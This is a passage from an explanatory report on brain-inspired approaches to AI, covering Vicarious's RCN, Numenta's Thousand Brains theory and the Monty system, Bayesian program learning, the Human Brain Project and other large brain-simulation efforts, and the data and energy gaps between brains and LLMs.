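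The Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) solved 66.6% of the CAPTCHAs from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. Security researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1% of them. For reCAPTCHA, RCN learned the letters from 260 clean images, five for each uppercase and lowercase letter. A deep network trained on 2.3 million images was more accurate, at about 90%, but its accuracy fell to 38.4% with 15% more space between the letters. RCN's accuracy improved with wider spacing, as a human reader's would.

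The deep network had apparently learned patterns specific to one CAPTCHA generator, while RCN had a model of letters. But much of RCN's model came from its designers, who built in assumptions about how outlines bend and overlap. These assumptions suit letters well, since letters are nearly all outline. George and his colleagues had no comparable result for photographs of animals or furniture, where texture and depth matter more. Vicarious moved into warehouse robots, and Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it in 2022. George went to DeepMind and later to the Astera Institute.

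### Clone-structured cognitive graphs

In 2021 George and colleagues published a model of the hippocampus, the clone-structured cognitive graph, which learns a map from a stream of observations. Because different places can look the same, the model gives each observation several hidden states, called clones, and learns which clone tends to follow which. The clones serve the same purpose as the cells within an HTM minicolumn, but the links between them are probabilities.

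Suppose the rat from earlier sections runs round a loop, past a pond, a patch of grass, a log and a second patch of grass that looks just like the first. A model that uses only what the rat sees now would predict the pond and the log equally often after grass. A clone-structured graph can predict better if it has two clones for grass.

At first the clones mean nothing. Suppose that the pond and the log each lead to either clone with probability 0.5, and that by chance clone 1 leads to the log with probability 0.6 and to the pond with 0.4, while clone 2 does the reverse. The rat now sees the pond, then grass, then the log. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the grass was clone 1 is

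(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

For grass between the log and the pond, the probability of clone 1 is 0.4. The model then adjusts its links to fit these estimates, so the pond now leads to clone 1 with probability 0.6. When the model goes over the same experience again, the links into and out of clone 1 both make that clone more likely after the pond, and its probability there rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. Further rounds raise it to 0.84, 0.96 and over 0.99. By then, although the model was not given the number of patches, clone 1 stands for the grass after the pond and clone 2 for the grass after the log.

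The full model also includes the animal's actions. George and colleagues tested it in simulated rooms where many positions looked identical. The model learned the layouts from random walks, found shortcuts it had never taken, and joined the maps of two rooms that shared a patch of floor. It also reproduced some odd behaviour of real hippocampal cells, such as firing on only one lap of a repeated circuit.

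Later evidence from animals gives the model more support than most cortical theories have. In 2025 Weinan Sun and colleagues recorded thousands of hippocampal neurons as mice learned two slightly different virtual tracks. The activity was similar for the two tracks at first and grew steadily more distinct. A hidden Markov model, the general type that includes clone-structured graphs, went through similar stages, but LSTMs and transformers trained in the usual way did not naturally do so. However, this supports a theory of the hippocampus, not the neocortex. The model has also mostly handled small worlds in which each observation comes from a short list, so another system has to convert camera images into items on that list.

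### The Thousand Brains theory

Hawkins's current theory draws on a different feature of the brain's navigation system. Grid cells, in an area of older cortex next to the hippocampus, fire when an animal reaches any of a set of evenly spaced points. These cells track the animal's location as it moves. In 2019 Hawkins and colleagues proposed that every cortical column contains similar cells, which track where on an object the column's patch of skin or retina is sensing.

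In the traditional account of vision, low-level areas detect edges, higher areas combine these into shapes, and only the highest recognise whole objects. The Thousand Brains theory holds instead that a single cortical column can learn a complete object, even though it senses only a small patch at a time. The column links each sensation to a location in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object. A column that receives input from one fingertip could learn the shape of a mug as the finger moves over it. Many columns would have their own models of the same mug and agree by "voting", exchanging guesses about what the object is and how it is positioned. Hawkins thinks that the cortex also represents abstract subjects, such as mathematics and politics, in reference frames.

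Brain scans have shown signals resembling those of grid cells in some areas of the human neocortex, but nobody has shown that every column has such cells. The theory also assigns the column an important function, while Horton and Adams suspect it has none. A weaker version of the theory might need only a repeating local circuit that combines sensations with locations. Engineers can test whether such a circuit is useful even if neuroscientists have not found one in the brain.

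### How Monty identifies a mug

The Thousand Brains Project began at Numenta and is now an independent non-profit partly funded by the Gates Foundation. It has built a system called Monty, named after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurements of Monty's capabilities.

Monty consists of sensor modules that turn raw data into messages in a standard format, learning modules that play the role of cortical columns, and a motor system that moves the sensors. Each message gives the location of a small patch of surface, its orientation (which way it faces and how it curves) and optional features such as colour. Because every module uses the same format, engineers can add sensors or learning modules without redesigning the rest.

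In the published tests, Monty received a human-supplied label identifying an object as a mug and giving its orientation. Monty then scanned the surface and stored a list of points, each with a location on the mug, an orientation and a colour. One observation was enough to store a point. Monty could view the mug by turning a sensor at a fixed position, as an eye does, or by moving a simulated camera closely along the surface, as a finger would. Unlike a finger, the camera could detect colour.

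To recognise the mug later, a learning module starts with a single patch, which might come from almost anywhere on many objects. For every stored point on every object it has learned, it works out how the object would have to be turned for the stored patch to match the sensed one. This produces thousands of hypotheses, each with an object, a rotation, a location and a running score for the evidence. Because Monty calculates the rotation from the patch, it can recognise an object in an orientation it has never sensed.

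The sensor then moves, and each hypothesis predicts where on the object it should now be:

new location = old location + R⁻¹v

Here v is the movement through space, R is the rotation of the object under that hypothesis, and R⁻¹ undoes the rotation, which converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. If the finger moves four centimetres to the right, it goes part of the way round the side of an upright mug, but towards the rim of a mug lying down with its opening to the right. Monty compares what it now senses with the points stored near each predicted location. A hypothesis's score rises if the surface has the right shape and falls if it doesn't. A matching colour can raise the score, but a different colour can't lower it, because the same kind of object can come in different colours.

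Movement matters because a list of features would not be enough to identify an object. The mug in one test had flat and curved red patches that would fit a red bowl equally well, and only their arrangement distinguished the two. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or after 500 steps. If several rotations of the same object remain tied for long enough, as they would for a plain cup without a handle, Monty reports that the object is symmetrical.

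Monty can also choose movements that will distinguish between its leading guesses. If its best guess is a mug and its second is a soup can, it lines up the two stored models and finds the point on the mug that is farthest from any point on the can. That point is on the handle, so Monty moves the sensor to where the handle should be. In the simulator the sensor jumps straight there, which a real arm could not do.

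When a system has several sensors, its learning modules can vote. If one finger is touching what may be the rim of a mug, its module uses the distance between the fingers to work out where on the mug a second finger would be. If the second finger's module already rates that location as likely, that module's score for the hypothesis rises. Two modules that both rate a mug as likely support each other only if their estimates of its position and orientation also match.

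### Monty's results

The tests used 77 household objects from the YCB dataset, such as cutlery, cups and boxes. Monty learned each object from 14 angles in a simulator and then had to name it and report its rotation. The researchers made the task harder by adding random errors to Monty's sensor readings, including location errors of about two millimetres, and by turning the objects to new angles.

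| Condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar angles, no noise | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New angles, noise and every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is the most impressive, because Monty had never seen the objects in that colour and several have similar shapes. Image-recognition networks tend to rely heavily on texture. The rotation errors look slightly better than they otherwise would, because they cover only objects that Monty named correctly and, for symmetrical objects, are measured from whichever of the tied rotations is closest to the truth.

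When the finger-like version used its models to choose where to look, accuracy rose only from 95.6% to 96.4% and the typical number of steps fell only from 30 to 28. Adding modules that vote helped more, greatly reducing the number of steps while leaving accuracy about the same.

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, which apply the network design behind language models to images. They kept Monty's sensor at a fixed point so that it received no more of each object than the networks did. After one view of each object, Monty named about half of them correctly, compared with about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for random guessing. That transformer had trained on the images 75 times. With only one pass through them, as Monty had, it did little better than chance. After eight views, Monty reached 88%, although its average rotation error was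 still 46 degrees. A transformer pretrained on 14 million other images could match Monty at naming objects, but not at estimating their rotation from so few views.

In a test of continual learning, the systems learned the objects one at a time and had to remember the earlier ones. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly over the 77 objects, while the transformer, even with its earlier training, overwrote what it had learned. This is an advantage for a machine that has to keep learning, but it is partly a result of Monty storing a separate model for each object. Learning about a fork cannot alter the model of a mug, though similar objects may become harder to tell apart. Leadholm and colleagues reply that an earlier model with a fixed amount of memory also avoided severe forgetting, and that Monty ended up with about 4 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 86 million. They did not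 give the transformer the usual remedies for forgetting, such as retraining it on stored examples of earlier objects.

Monty's training took far less computation than either transformer's, but how much less depends on whether pretraining is counted. Its training took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than the pretrained transformer's. Nearly all of that difference comes from pretraining, in which the transformer went through the 14 million images 90 times. Engineers do this pretraining once and can then adapt the network to many tasks. Counting only the 25 passes through the YCB images reduces the ratio to about 11,000. The same calculation gives about 34,000 for the transformer trained from scratch (the paper misprints this figure as "34,0000").

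Recognition also took less computation for the accuracy Monty achieved, but the amount needed rises in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. Without some way to merge or share models, a Monty that had learned 77,000 objects would need about a thousand times as much computation to recognise one as it does with 77. The researchers hope to solve this by building its models of objects out of shared parts.

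The Thousand Brains Project's announcement of the results, *Major Milestone Alert*, claimed that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" and is eight orders of magnitude more efficient. The evidence supports the more cautious paper, which calls Monty's development "nascent" and says that its main purpose was not to show that Monty is better than every other learning system. Monty learns the shapes of a few dozen isolated, motionless objects very quickly, but nobody has yet shown that the method works as well in a cluttered room.

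### What Monty cannot yet do

Monty's published tests cover only recognizing objects and their positions. Leadholm and colleagues say they left out objects that move or change, objects made of other objects, and actions that change the world instead of just moving a sensor. They also did not test whether Monty can learn without labels, as it is meant to.

Moving objects are a gap in both the theory and the software. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* explains that the theory so far covers only the static structure of the world, and describes how the team hopes to extend it. A system that knows only a stapler's shape cannot predict what will happen when someone presses it. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) adds that Monty does not record the order in which it meets features, so a path from a smooth patch over a curve to an edge provides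 the same evidence as the reverse path. This matters little for a mug, which has the same shape whichever way a finger crosses it, but it would matter more for a stapler, because opening and closing involve the same positions in opposite orders.

The team has begun work on some of these problems. *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a Thousand Brains Project presentation on the project's history, lists compositional models, object behaviours, a robot hackathon and an ultrasound project. Language and abstract thought are further away. At the project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025) session that December, people were still asking how soon Monty would learn language and how it would plan. Hawkins's claim that reference frames underlie mathematics and politics therefore remains untested in software.

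Monty is relevant to the question of drives because it learns what objects look like without any reward. But its designers gave it the task of naming objects and wrote the rules that make it scan a surface, follow a curve or check a handle, so it isn't a cortex acting entirely on its own. Leadholm and colleagues think reinforcement learning could be added but leave this for later.

### Bayesian program learning

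Cortical anatomy may not be necessary for learning from very few examples. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Bayesian program learning (BPL), a system that can learn a new handwritten character from one picture. It performs Bayesian inference but has no columns, layers or neurons. Lake and his colleagues tested it on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people.

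BPL treats a character as a short program for drawing it. The program for a T, for example, might specify one horizontal stroke and a vertical one that starts at its middle. The generative model has three steps, which multiply together:

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

Here ψ is the program for the character, θ is one person's slightly shaky attempt to carry it out, and I is the resulting picture. BPL learned the probabilities from recordings of people's pen movements for 30 of the alphabets. These probabilities cover how many strokes a character usually has, what shapes the strokes take and how they tend to join.

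Given a picture of a new character, BPL searches for the few programs most likely to have produced it. To decide whether a second picture shows the same character, it calculates how likely those programs are to produce that picture too, allowing for variation in hand movements. In the main test, BPL was given one example of each of 20 new characters from the same alphabet and had to match another picture to one of them. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people, 13.5% for a standard deep network and 8% for a network designed specifically to compare pairs of images.

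BPL can also draw new versions of an unfamiliar character after seeing one example. Human judges could distinguish its drawings from people's only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. An ordinary classifier can't draw new versions because it has no model of how people make characters.

Neural networks soon caught up on the matching task, with more training data. In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.5% for a network that compares two images by alternating its attention between them. In a progress report two years later, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum pointed out that the best networks had trained on an enlarged set of characters. With the original training set, the neural networks they listed had error rates above 13%, while George's RCN had a rate of 7.3%. Lake and his colleagues also complained that most researchers had worked only on matching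 and ignored other things people can do with a new character, such as drawing it or inventing others in the same style.

BPL's success suggests that good assumptions about how images are produced reduce the data a model needs, whether or not those assumptions come from the brain. BPL beat RCN on handwriting, probably because it modelled pen strokes as well as outlines. This also limited it, since a model of pen strokes is no use for recognising objects such as dogs. Tenenbaum and others later built systems, such as DreamCoder, that write programs in other fields and build up their own libraries of useful parts.

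In 2023 Victor Boutin and colleagues tested diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, on sketching everyday objects from a single example. The models came closer to people than earlier networks had, but their sketches were less original and harder to recognise than human ones.

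## The Human Brain Project and other large projects to copy the brain

Monty and the Recursive Cortical Network borrow a few principles from the brain without modeling its cells. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), took the opposite approach. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate brain tissue in biological detail, starting with a column of rat cortex on an IBM supercomputer. He was betting that a model with enough correct detail would behave like the real tissue, even if nobody yet understood how the tissue worked.

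At a TED conference in July 2009, Markram said that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, a 2019 article in The Atlantic, reports that he offered to send the 2019 conference "a hologram to talk to you". Markram's second and much larger programme, the Human Brain Project, began in October 2013 with the promise of €1 billion over ten years, much of it from the European Union. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The Swiss government paid for most of Blue Brain, which ran alongside the Human Brain Project and closed in December 2024.

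People still disagree about whether the Human Brain Project succeeded, partly because it made two promises and they judge it by different ones. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the original grant proposal, which aimed to build a computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Markram went further and said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain cell by cell within a decade. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the project might never have received funding without such an ambitious goal.

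### A piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain published its best-known result in October 2015. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex that handles touch from the hind leg in two-week-old rats. The model had about 31,000 neurons and eight million connections between pairs of them. Because one neuron usually touches another at several points, those connections contained about 37 million synapses.

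Nobody had mapped this tissue synapse by synapse, so the researchers had to infer most of it from samples. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Only 2,052 of these took up enough stain for experts to classify them by shape, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. The researchers distinguished 55 types of neuron by shape, or 207 when they also considered electrical behaviour. They then copied the traced neurons, with small random variations, until they had enough to fill the volume. On average, each traced neuron was the basis for about 30 neurons in the model.

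The software worked out the wiring from the positions of the neurons' branches. It recorded a possible synapse wherever the branches of two neurons came close enough, then discarded candidates until the density of synapses and the number of synapses per connection matched measurements from real tissue. The resulting diagram describes the wiring of a statistically typical piece of cortex, not that of any actual rat.

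Markram and his colleagues then repeated published experiments on the model. It reproduced many of the results without being tuned to do so, which is good evidence that their guesses were right on average. They also found that the circuit could switch sharply between a state in which its neurons fired together and one in which they fired more independently, depending on physiological conditions such as the calcium level around the cells. This is a real finding about cortical tissue, but it doesn't explain what the tissue computes. The model also omitted lasting changes in synapse strength, so it could not learn.

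Blue Brain later extended the model to about 4.2 million neurons. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, published in 2025, used a part of it with about 210,000 neurons to study the electrical signal that follows a flick of a rat's whisker. The researchers imitated the flick by activating some fibres from the thalamus, and the firing in each layer closely matched recordings from living animals. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues described the larger model's physiology in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, published in January 2026, over a year after Blue Brain closed.

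Other neuroscientists have questioned whether making a model larger is useful in itself. Anne Churchland, then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, used models of hundreds of thousands of neurons in her research. Futurism's *Oversold Science* quotes her as saying it wasn't clear what she would gain from 70 billion.

### The revolt of 2014

The Human Brain Project ran into trouble within a year. Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and a network of 18 laboratories left. On 7 July 2014, European neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, which said the project had been divisive from the beginning. More than 150 scientists signed at first, and according to Scientific American the number soon passed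 800. The signatories threatened to boycott the project unless the Commission reviewed its management and science.

The scientific complaint about the Human Brain Project was that it would not explain how the brain works. Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, told Scientific American that it was a narrow computing project that lacked "a realistic plan for understanding brain function". Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent wrote in *Nature*, in a passage reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the project was becoming an expensive exercise in managing databases and looking for new computer designs.

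A mediation committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project reported in March 2015. All but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. They told the project to choose a smaller number of concrete goals achievable in the time available, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and open part of its budget to outside researchers. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) adds that the committee wanted the planned simulation broken into smaller parts and thought a few scientists, notably Markram, had too much power.

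Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the project's board had already voted on 26 February to disband the executive committee, and that a governing board of 22 members took over. Markram called the mediators' recommendations constructive. In Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*, he said they would speed progress towards "a CERN for the brain", meaning a permanent European research centre like the one for particle physics.

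### Atlases, patients and EBRAINS

After 2015 the project focused on mapping the brain and building tools for other scientists. Its human brain atlas combines three-dimensional maps of about 200 structures, made from postmortem brains, and records how much each structure varies between people. While making the atlas, researchers identified six new areas in the prefrontal cortex.

The project also found a medical use for much coarser simulations. In a personalised model of an epileptic patient's brain, equations describe the average activity of whole regions instead of individual cells, and the connections between regions are based on the patient's scans. Surgeons hope to use such models to find where seizures begin. The French trial EPINOV recruited 356 people to test whether this improves the results of surgery.

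The Human Brain Project gathered its data and software into a platform called EBRAINS. By September 2023, when the project ended, EBRAINS offered about 160 tools and had about 8,500 users. Pipa and colleagues warn that the user count may include people who logged in only once. The European Commission rejected a request for €38 million to keep the platform running, reopened the competition a few months later and granted the money in January 2024, for work until 2026.

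Pipa and four other panellists, whom the European Commission appointed to assess all ten years of the Human Brain Project, credit it with more than 3,000 publications and a "transformative" effect on brain research. All five had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and their summary is much more positive than some of their detailed findings. The original proposal did not mention AI. When the project took it up later, small groups worked on separate problems, and the panel judged the result fragmented and its direct impact small. Few of the learning methods had reached EBRAINS. The panel also found that the robotics team had made only partial use of the project's brain models.

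Others judged the project more harshly. Frégnac, who had remained a member, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical physicist who left after signing the open letter, said he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project and had not seen one. O'Leary thought the project's lasting achievement was to bring together communities of scientists with common goals.

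The project built the infrastructure it promised, whose value will depend on how many scientists keep using it. It did not simulate a human brain and came nowhere near emulating one. Within the project, the teams that came closest to a theory of the brain's algorithms were small and started from an idea about what the brain computes. One used predictive coding to combine vision and touch in a robot. Another, led by Toon Van de Maele, who later helped design AXIOM, used active inference to model how the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex work together when an animal has to remember which way it last turned.

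### Why a detailed simulation need not reveal an algorithm

Many different circuits can produce the same activity. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of a circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Over 400,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range seen in real animals, though their connections and electrical properties varied widely. Since a realistic rhythm was not enough to identify the properties of three neurons, realistic brain waves cannot show that a model of 31,000 has the right ones.

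An early attempt to model the whole human cortex shows the same problem on a larger scale. In 2008 Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman built a model with a million neurons, taking its long-range wiring from scans of a human brain and its local circuits from the visual cortex of cats. The review *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* reports that the model produced spontaneous activity and waves like those in a living brain, but was extremely sensitive to its starting conditions. Even if its average activity had been correct, that would not have shown that it handled any particular piece of information as a brain would.

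In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much researchers could learn if they removed this uncertainty and got every detail right. They used an accurate simulation of every transistor in the processor from an early Atari games console, and ran three games on it, including Donkey Kong. They disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. These transistors carried out basic operations that happened to matter in that game, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". None of the standard neuroscience methods they tried revealed how the chip worked, which engineers already knew.

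A brain simulation also needs something to learn, a way to learn it and enough time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that the Human Brain Project's leaders had "no clue how to get a large system like that to learn". Pipa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that supercomputers typically took several minutes to simulate one second of brain activity at the level of cells. At three minutes per second, simulating one day of a rat's life would take six months. Most of the learning that interests AI researchers takes days or years, so they could not just run such a model and wait for it to learn.

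The rat model also had no body, so nothing it did could change the input it received next. In the whisker experiment, the researchers chose which fibres to activate. A real rat sweeps its whiskers over a berry, eats it and feels less hungry. The Human Brain Project's engineers recognised part of this problem and built a platform that connects brain models to real or simulated robots. But a body does not give a model a reason to act, and a simulated cortex has no hypothalamus to make it hungry. Izhikevich and Edelman included a dopamine reward signal in their model, but such a signal teaches an animal something useful only if the right events trigger it.

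Simulation has an advantage over experiments on living brains because researchers can record from every neuron at once, then rerun the same second of activity with one connection removed. This makes simulation a good way to test an idea about the cortex's algorithm, but the idea usually has to come from somewhere else.

Recent simulations are far larger but face the same difficulties. The Tokyo team's 2025 model of the mouse cortex has over 300 times as many neurons as Markram's piece of rat cortex. The Jülich researchers' network is about 2,000 times larger than the Tokyo model, though its neurons are much simpler. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation with up to 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. It reproduced the slow signals that appear in brain scans of a resting person, but the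 researchers had adjusted its settings to fit those scans, so the match is little evidence that it computes what a brain does.

### Projects with other goals

The US BRAIN Initiative, announced in 2013, avoided the argument over simulation by not planning a central model. It pays many separate teams to develop tools for recording, mapping and altering brain activity. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reports that the National Institutes of Health sought $4.5 billion for it over 12 years. Its results include an atlas of the whole mouse brain, published in 2023, which distinguishes about 5,300 types of cell by their active genes. John Ngai, who directs the initiative, defended gathering data without a hypothesis, telling Scientific American that "big science is not always about moonshots". This approach made a public failure much less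 likely, but it also leaves nobody responsible for turning the initiative's catalogues into a theory.

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) was much closer in its aim to AI research. The research agency of the US intelligence services began funding it in 2016, at a cost of about $100 million, in the hope that the wiring of the cortex would reveal rules that engineers could use in machine learning. Scientists showed videos to a mouse while recording from about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. They then cut that tissue into more than 25,000 thin slices, photographed the slices with electron microscopes and used AI to trace the cells. The map, published in April 2025, contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

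This combination lets researchers compare what a neuron responds to with what it is connected to. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, even when they were in different layers or visual areas. They had controlled for how close the neurons' branches came, so position alone could not explain the preference. Artificial networks they trained to classify images developed a similar pattern, and removing connections between similar units harmed the networks more than removing random connections.

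The finding fits the old idea that neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. But other learning rules, or growth before the mouse opened its eyes, could have produced the same pattern. Artificial networks trained with backpropagation also developed it, so it does little to distinguish the brain's learning rule from backpropagation. MICrONS has therefore narrowed the possibilities without identifying the algorithm its funders wanted. To identify it, researchers would probably have to watch connections change as an animal learns.

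The Human Brain Project's two neuromorphic machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, were among its more successful products, though both began as separate projects. SpiNNaker, designed at the University of Manchester, uses up to a million small digital processors of the kind found in mobile phones. It runs networks of spiking neurons at the speed of a real brain, which suits it to controlling robots. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, represents neurons with analogue circuits whose voltages behave like those in a cell. According to Pipa and colleagues, it runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, so it could simulate a day of neural activity in about nine seconds. That would overcome the time problem for networks small enough to fit on it.

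The Human Brain Project paid for second versions of both machines and for much of the software that made them available to outside scientists. Researchers have used them to test learning methods such as e-prop, which adjusts connections in a spiking network using signals that a real synapse might have. SpiNNcloud Systems, a company in Dresden, now sells machines based on SpiNNaker2. Fast, cheap hardware makes it easier to try several learning methods, though this work has not established which one the brain uses.

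Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit founded in 2015 by Hiroshi Yamakawa and others, aims to build general intelligence by copying how the brain's parts fit together. It assumes that engineers can imitate each part, such as the hippocampus or basal ganglia, with a machine learning module, and then connect the modules in the same way as the parts of the brain. Volunteers draw diagrams of the known connections between regions and propose a job for each region that is consistent with those connections. Programmers can then write modules to do those jobs.

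This method needs much less biological detail than Blue Brain's, and the diagrams give programmers a definite design to build. It includes the parts below the cortex from the start, so its designers have to ask what rewards the machine will receive. But several sets of jobs may fit the same diagram, and the initiative has relied on volunteers and small budgets. So far it has produced diagrams and models of individual parts, but no complete working system.

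In 2016 China approved a plan for a national brain project whose main aims included brain-inspired computing and treating brain disease. In August 2025 engineers at Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a neuromorphic computer with more than two billion artificial neurons. It ran a DeepSeek language model, among other programs. A month later the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a pair of language models whose artificial neurons communicate partly through spikes. Its designers adapted a language model made by Alibaba, mainly to process long texts with less computation. Both projects copy how neurons signal and save energy, but neither is an attempt to work out how the cortex learns.

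### Astera and Flourish

The largest new funding commitments are private. The Astera Institute, a Californian non-profit co-founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has hired Dileep George, whose earlier work includes the Recursive Cortical Network. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion to George's programme over the next decade. In December 2025, Astera (2025) had announced at least $600 million over a decade for neuroscience led by Doris Tsao, known for showing how the brain represents faces. If the two sums are separate, Astera plans to spend more than twice as much as the Human Brain Project received.

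George's team wants to build systems that learn continuously, plan far ahead and need few examples. McCaleb argues that the industry has put nearly all its money into larger transformers and could be missing better designs. His case depends on how neglected the alternatives are, which would justify some spending on them even if they were less likely to succeed than transformers. He does not say that transformers will stop improving.

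Tsao suspects that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining a stock of elementary parts according to rules, much as we build sentences from words. Her team plans to record from large numbers of neurons to identify the parts and rules, then stimulate neurons in new combinations to create or change what an animal perceives. This is a more demanding test than those Blue Brain's models passed, because if the researchers have the rules wrong, they should fail to produce the perceptions they predict.

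Tsao's results are supposed to guide George's designs, and problems in those designs are supposed to suggest new experiments. Astera's *Neuro-AI* says that the AI team will measure its progress on tasks that people still do much better than the best AI. This is a sensible way to look for missing abilities, but ordinary AI may learn the chosen tasks before the brain-inspired systems do. Neither programme has reported results from its new work. Astera says it will share the neuroscience outside traditional journals, so other scientists will have to judge it without the usual peer review.

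Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, has the more commercial aim of cutting AI's power use by more than a factor of ten. The company points out that a high-end graphics card uses about 30 times as much power as a human brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) cites a Wired report that Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money.

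Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, and to study cortical columns. Horton and Adams question whether columns do anything, but a detailed map of the tissue could reveal useful circuits whether or not they form columns. However, MICrONS has already produced such a map without finding a learning algorithm, so Flourish will need other experiments too. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it wants to release a model that keeps learning on a phone or similar device, which would give outsiders their first chance to test its claims.

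## Whether copying the brain leads to general intelligence

The investors in Astera and Flourish rely on an argument with four premises: the brain proves that general intelligence is possible, it needs far less data and power than today's AI, it keeps learning throughout life, and engineers can find its main principles long before anyone fully understands it.

Hardly anyone disputes that the brain shows general intelligence is possible. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that human societies developed language, science and a $100 trillion economy from scratch over thousands of years, so machines that used the same algorithms could too. This is true almost by definition, because a machine that failed would not have copied the algorithms correctly. But the argument doesn't show how hard the copying is, or whether some other design will reach general intelligence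 first.

### Data and power

Science and Culture's *What Makes a Mind?* (2026) cites an estimate by Gaurav Suri and James McClelland that an LLM learns from roughly 100,000 times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. The ratio depends on the model and the person. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion fragments of text, or perhaps 11 trillion words. A child encounters at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, so the ratio is at least about 110,000. For someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 70 years, or about 770 million words in total, it would be about 14,000.

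These ratios count only words. *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (Science and Culture, 2026) points out that people also learn from sight, touch and the results of their own actions, and that they choose what to learn from. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that a child receives more data than an LLM. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes, compared with roughly 60 trillion in Llama's training text. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people blind from birth learn to talk and reason well without it, so vision can't explain most of the gap.

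LLMs also learn far more facts than any person does, in dozens of languages, which accounts for some of the extra text they need. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained language models on no more than 100 million words. The best entry beat some models trained on trillions of words, though the tests mostly covered grammar and simple comprehension. A model can evidently learn grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but nobody has trained one to reason like an adult on that amount of text.

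Evolutionary pretraining can't explain much of the gap, because the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that even a small version of Llama 3.1 needs about 12 gigabytes of memory. Whatever the genome stores about language must also work for every language, since genes don't vary with the language a child learns. Evolution is therefore more likely to have supplied a good way of learning than a stock of knowledge. This helps the case for copying the brain, because engineers hope to find a good way of learning there.

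The energy gap is also large. A brain uses about 20 watts, which adds up to about 5 megawatt-hours by the age of 30. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million hours of processor time, on processors rated at 700 watts each. That comes to almost 22,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as 4,000 brains use in their first 30 years.

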